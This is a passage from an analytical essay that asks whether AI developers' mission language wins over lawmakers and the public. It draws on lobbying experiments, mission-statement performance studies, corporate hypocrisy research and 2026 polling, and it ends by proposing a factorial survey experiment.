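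Lobbyists can also try to reach officials through the public. In *Are citizens responsive to interest groups?* (2023), a consumer group sent versions of its campaign material to a representative sample of more than 5,000 people, and researchers surveyed them twice. The campaign affected what people intended to do as consumers but not their attitudes. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to change minds about AI policy with mission-themed advertising, because a consumer group has a better claim than an AI developer to speak for ordinary people.

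These experiments mostly test whether it matters who is asking, not whether a public-interest argument helps. Real lobbying campaigns are poor evidence of how well such arguments work because lobbyists choose their arguments to suit the occasion. OpenAI, for example, tended to cite its mission when it was offering something rather than when it was resisting a bill. A researcher who counted the outcomes might find that mission arguments succeed more often simply because the company used them for its more popular requests.

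The evidence on whether AI developers' mission language persuades officials is anecdotal. Anthropic says congressional offices asked it to turn its framework into a bill, but its mission, its knowledge of the technology or its advocacy spending could each explain the request. Dave Kasten says that offices attributed Leading the Future's wishes to OpenAI, which suggests that some staff pay more attention to money than to stated purposes.

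A developer's moral language can also backfire with officials. David Sacks saw Anthropic's moral language as a lobbying tactic. The two attorneys general who took OpenAI's charitable purpose most seriously used it to extract commitments from the company.

Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2019) studied congressional staff systematically, though not on AI. Staff who had more contact with mass-membership groups relative to corporate ones judged public opinion more accurately, while corporate campaign contributions were associated with less accurate judgments. These findings are consistent with the critics' worry about access, but the study was about ordinary companies, so it does not show that a mission adds to a company's influence.

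### Mission statements and business results

For decades, management researchers have studied the cruder question of whether companies with mission statements do better. In theory, a mission could help by winning over investors, customers and regulators, and by giving staff direction. If the effect on outsiders were large, it should be partly visible in companies' financial results.

A meta-analysis by Desmidt, Prinzie and Decramer (2011) found a "small positive relation" between mission statements and financial performance, according to the abstract quoted in Lizares (2022), *Investigating the association of mission statement and performance*. By contrast, Rice Business' *Mission statements do nothing for corporate financial performance, research shows* reports that a review by Vikas Mittal, a marketing professor at Rice University, and a co-author found a correlation of statistically zero.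 Their evidence included a meta-analysis covering 1,945 companies and managers, and separate studies of 59 companies from the Financial Times 1000 and 136 large Canadian companies.

The two conclusions are closer than they seem. In a single sample of 1,945, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.04 to be statistically distinguishable from zero, and pooling studies that disagree raises that threshold. A very small real benefit could therefore show up in one analysis but not in another. Either way, having a mission statement explains little about how well a company does.

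The content of the statement may matter more. Lizares examined 247 companies listed in the Philippines and found that those with a mission statement performed better on average, as did those whose statements mentioned customers. Companies whose statements mentioned society or their public image performed worse. OpenAI's and Anthropic's mission sentences are entirely about humanity and never mention customers, so they resemble the statements associated with worse performance. But the finding is only a correlation, and companies in political or financial trouble may have more reason to write about society. A Philippine conglomerate also has little in common with an AI laboratory that raises money from people who share its hopes and fears.

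According to *Effectiveness of mission statements in organizations*, a review that also covers nonprofits and outcomes other than profit, a statement's effect depends on why and how the organization wrote it, what it contains and what individuals think of it. Simply comparing companies with and without mission statements is therefore unlikely to reveal much. This also suggests that the same sentence could impress one congressional aide and irritate another.

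### When a company breaks its word

Claiming to uphold a standard can also make a company look worse. Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009) defined corporate hypocrisy as the belief that a firm "claims to be something that it is not". In their first study, people saw a company's statement about its social responsibility and behavior that contradicted it. Those who saw the statement first thought the company more hypocritical than those who saw the behavior first.

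That study compared two companies that had both made statements, so it doesn't show that a company that breaks a promise fares worse than one that never promised anything. It does fit the AI cases in one respect. Companies looked more hypocritical when the statement came before the behavior that contradicted it, as it did when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

In *What to say and what to do*, Jung, Bhaduri and Ha-Brookshire (2020) randomly assigned 548 American consumers to one of six versions of a company, with or without a sustainability goal in its mission statement and with one of three records on sustainability. Overall, people thought the company less hypocritical when its mission statement had a clear sustainability goal. They also thought it less hypocritical when its conduct matched its statement. People who saw hypocrisy trusted the company less, which made them more willing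 to switch brands and less willing to stand by it.

A stated mission seems to earn a company some goodwill, which it can lose by acting inconsistently with that mission. This weakens the critics' case more than it first appears to, because a developer takes a risk when it uses mission language. But the company still benefits from the language, and can keep the goodwill if nobody catches it breaking its promises.

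*Corporate Social Hypocrisy and Firm Sales* (2019), which combined two experiments with ten years of data on 3,308 firms, found that consumers bought less from firms that falsely claimed to behave responsibly. Other research on conflicting reports about companies' conduct found that the most credible firms had the most to lose. This fits the case of Anthropic, whose leaked draft bill and weaker safety pledges drew criticism partly because it had presented itself as the careful AI company.

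A shopper who is disappointed in a clothing brand can buy another, but a senator who is disappointed in Anthropic may still want its advice on a model that nobody outside the company has seen. A hypocritical developer might therefore lose an official's goodwill but keep its access to that official.

### What the public thinks of AI companies

Missions have not won the AI industry much public trust, whatever they have done for developers in Washington. Ludwig (2026), in *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders*, reports a Pew Research Center finding that few people in the United States expect those leaders to act in the public's best interests. Johnson (2026), in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, wrote that most American voters do not trust the leaders of AI companies to make decisions in society's best interests. These findings suggest that most people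 do not believe the missions, though the questions did not ask about them directly.

Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found that in July, voters in battleground congressional districts disliked AI companies and their leaders and thought they had too much influence on lawmakers. This is the most direct polling evidence against the idea that missions have won the companies legitimacy.

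AI is more popular than its makers. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) put favorable views of AI at 46% and unfavorable ones at 45% in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reported that people trust AI's makers even less than AI. Hale's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (2026) reported that three in five people in Britain were not fans of the big AI companies, though YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular.

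Mission language could still have an effect, since people might trust AI companies even less if the companies talked only about profit. Pollsters also tend to ask about the industry as a whole. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked Americans a single question about the leaders of "major AI companies", so a respondent could have been thinking of Altman, Amodei or Elon Musk. A better poll would ask the same people to rate Anthropic, OpenAI and a developer that says less about benefiting humanity. Even then, differences in the ratings might come from the companies' products or from scandals, and many respondents would know ChatGPT much better than Anthropic.

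Low public trust should matter to lobbyists if politicians respond to public opinion more than to interest groups, as they did in the 2024 experiment. After midterms in which opposition to data centers helped decide key races, an official gains little by telling voters that an AI company approves of a bill. Mission language may still persuade officials in private meetings, where voters aren't listening and officials have technical questions to answer.

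### An experiment that could settle it

The obvious test is to show people the same proposal and attribute it to a public benefit corporation (PBC) with a safety mission, an ordinary company or a charity. With only those three versions, though, nobody could tell whether a difference came from the mission or the legal form. It would be better to vary the two separately. Each participant would read a short proposal, such as mandatory federal testing of advanced models combined with preemption of state laws, from an invented AI developer. Three facts would vary at random:

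- whether the developer is a charity, a PBC or an ordinary company
- whether its description includes a sentence about making advanced AI safe for everyone
- whether the proposal would raise or lower its own costs

That makes 12 versions. Participants would rate how far they support the proposal, whether the developer deserves a say and whether it is acting in its own interest. The pattern of results would distinguish between the main theories:

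| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The mission raises support mainly when the proposal saves the developer money | It distracts people from self-interest, as critics say |
| The mission raises support equally in both cases | People take it as a general reason for trust |
| The legal form matters and the mission sentence does not | People respond to structure more than to words |
| Neither matters, but the cost to the developer does | People judge developers by what they stand to gain |
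| Nothing matters | People judge the proposal on its content, or have already made up their minds about AI companies |

The public part would be affordable. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each of two groups is:

n ≈ 16 × (s ÷ d)²

Here s is the standard deviation of the answers, a measure of how much they vary, and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. If s is one point on a five-point scale and d is 0.16 (the gap between business and cause groups in the lobbying experiments), each group needs 625 people, or 1,250 in all. The first row of the table compares two differences, so detecting an effect of the same size there would take about four times as many people, or 5,000.

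Legislative staff are the audience that matters most, and far fewer of them will answer a survey. With 100 in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 points or more, so each staffer should judge several proposals. Researchers should tell participants that the developers are invented, because fake letters to real offices waste public time and make officials less willing to take part in research.

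Two additions would make the results more useful. After the first rating, half the participants could learn that the developer had weakened a published safety promise, and then rate it again. Some of the developers would have no stated mission, so this would show whether weakening a promise does more damage to a company with one. Staff could also pick four witnesses for a hearing from ten short profiles, which is much closer to their real work than rating a company's trustworthiness.

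If staff picked the leading developers every time, with or without a mission, the result would be hard to interpret. The mission might never have mattered, or it might have helped years ago, before the companies became familiar witnesses whom staff invited by default. To separate those explanations, the researchers could run the same exercise on a newer technology, where officials have not yet decided whom to invite.
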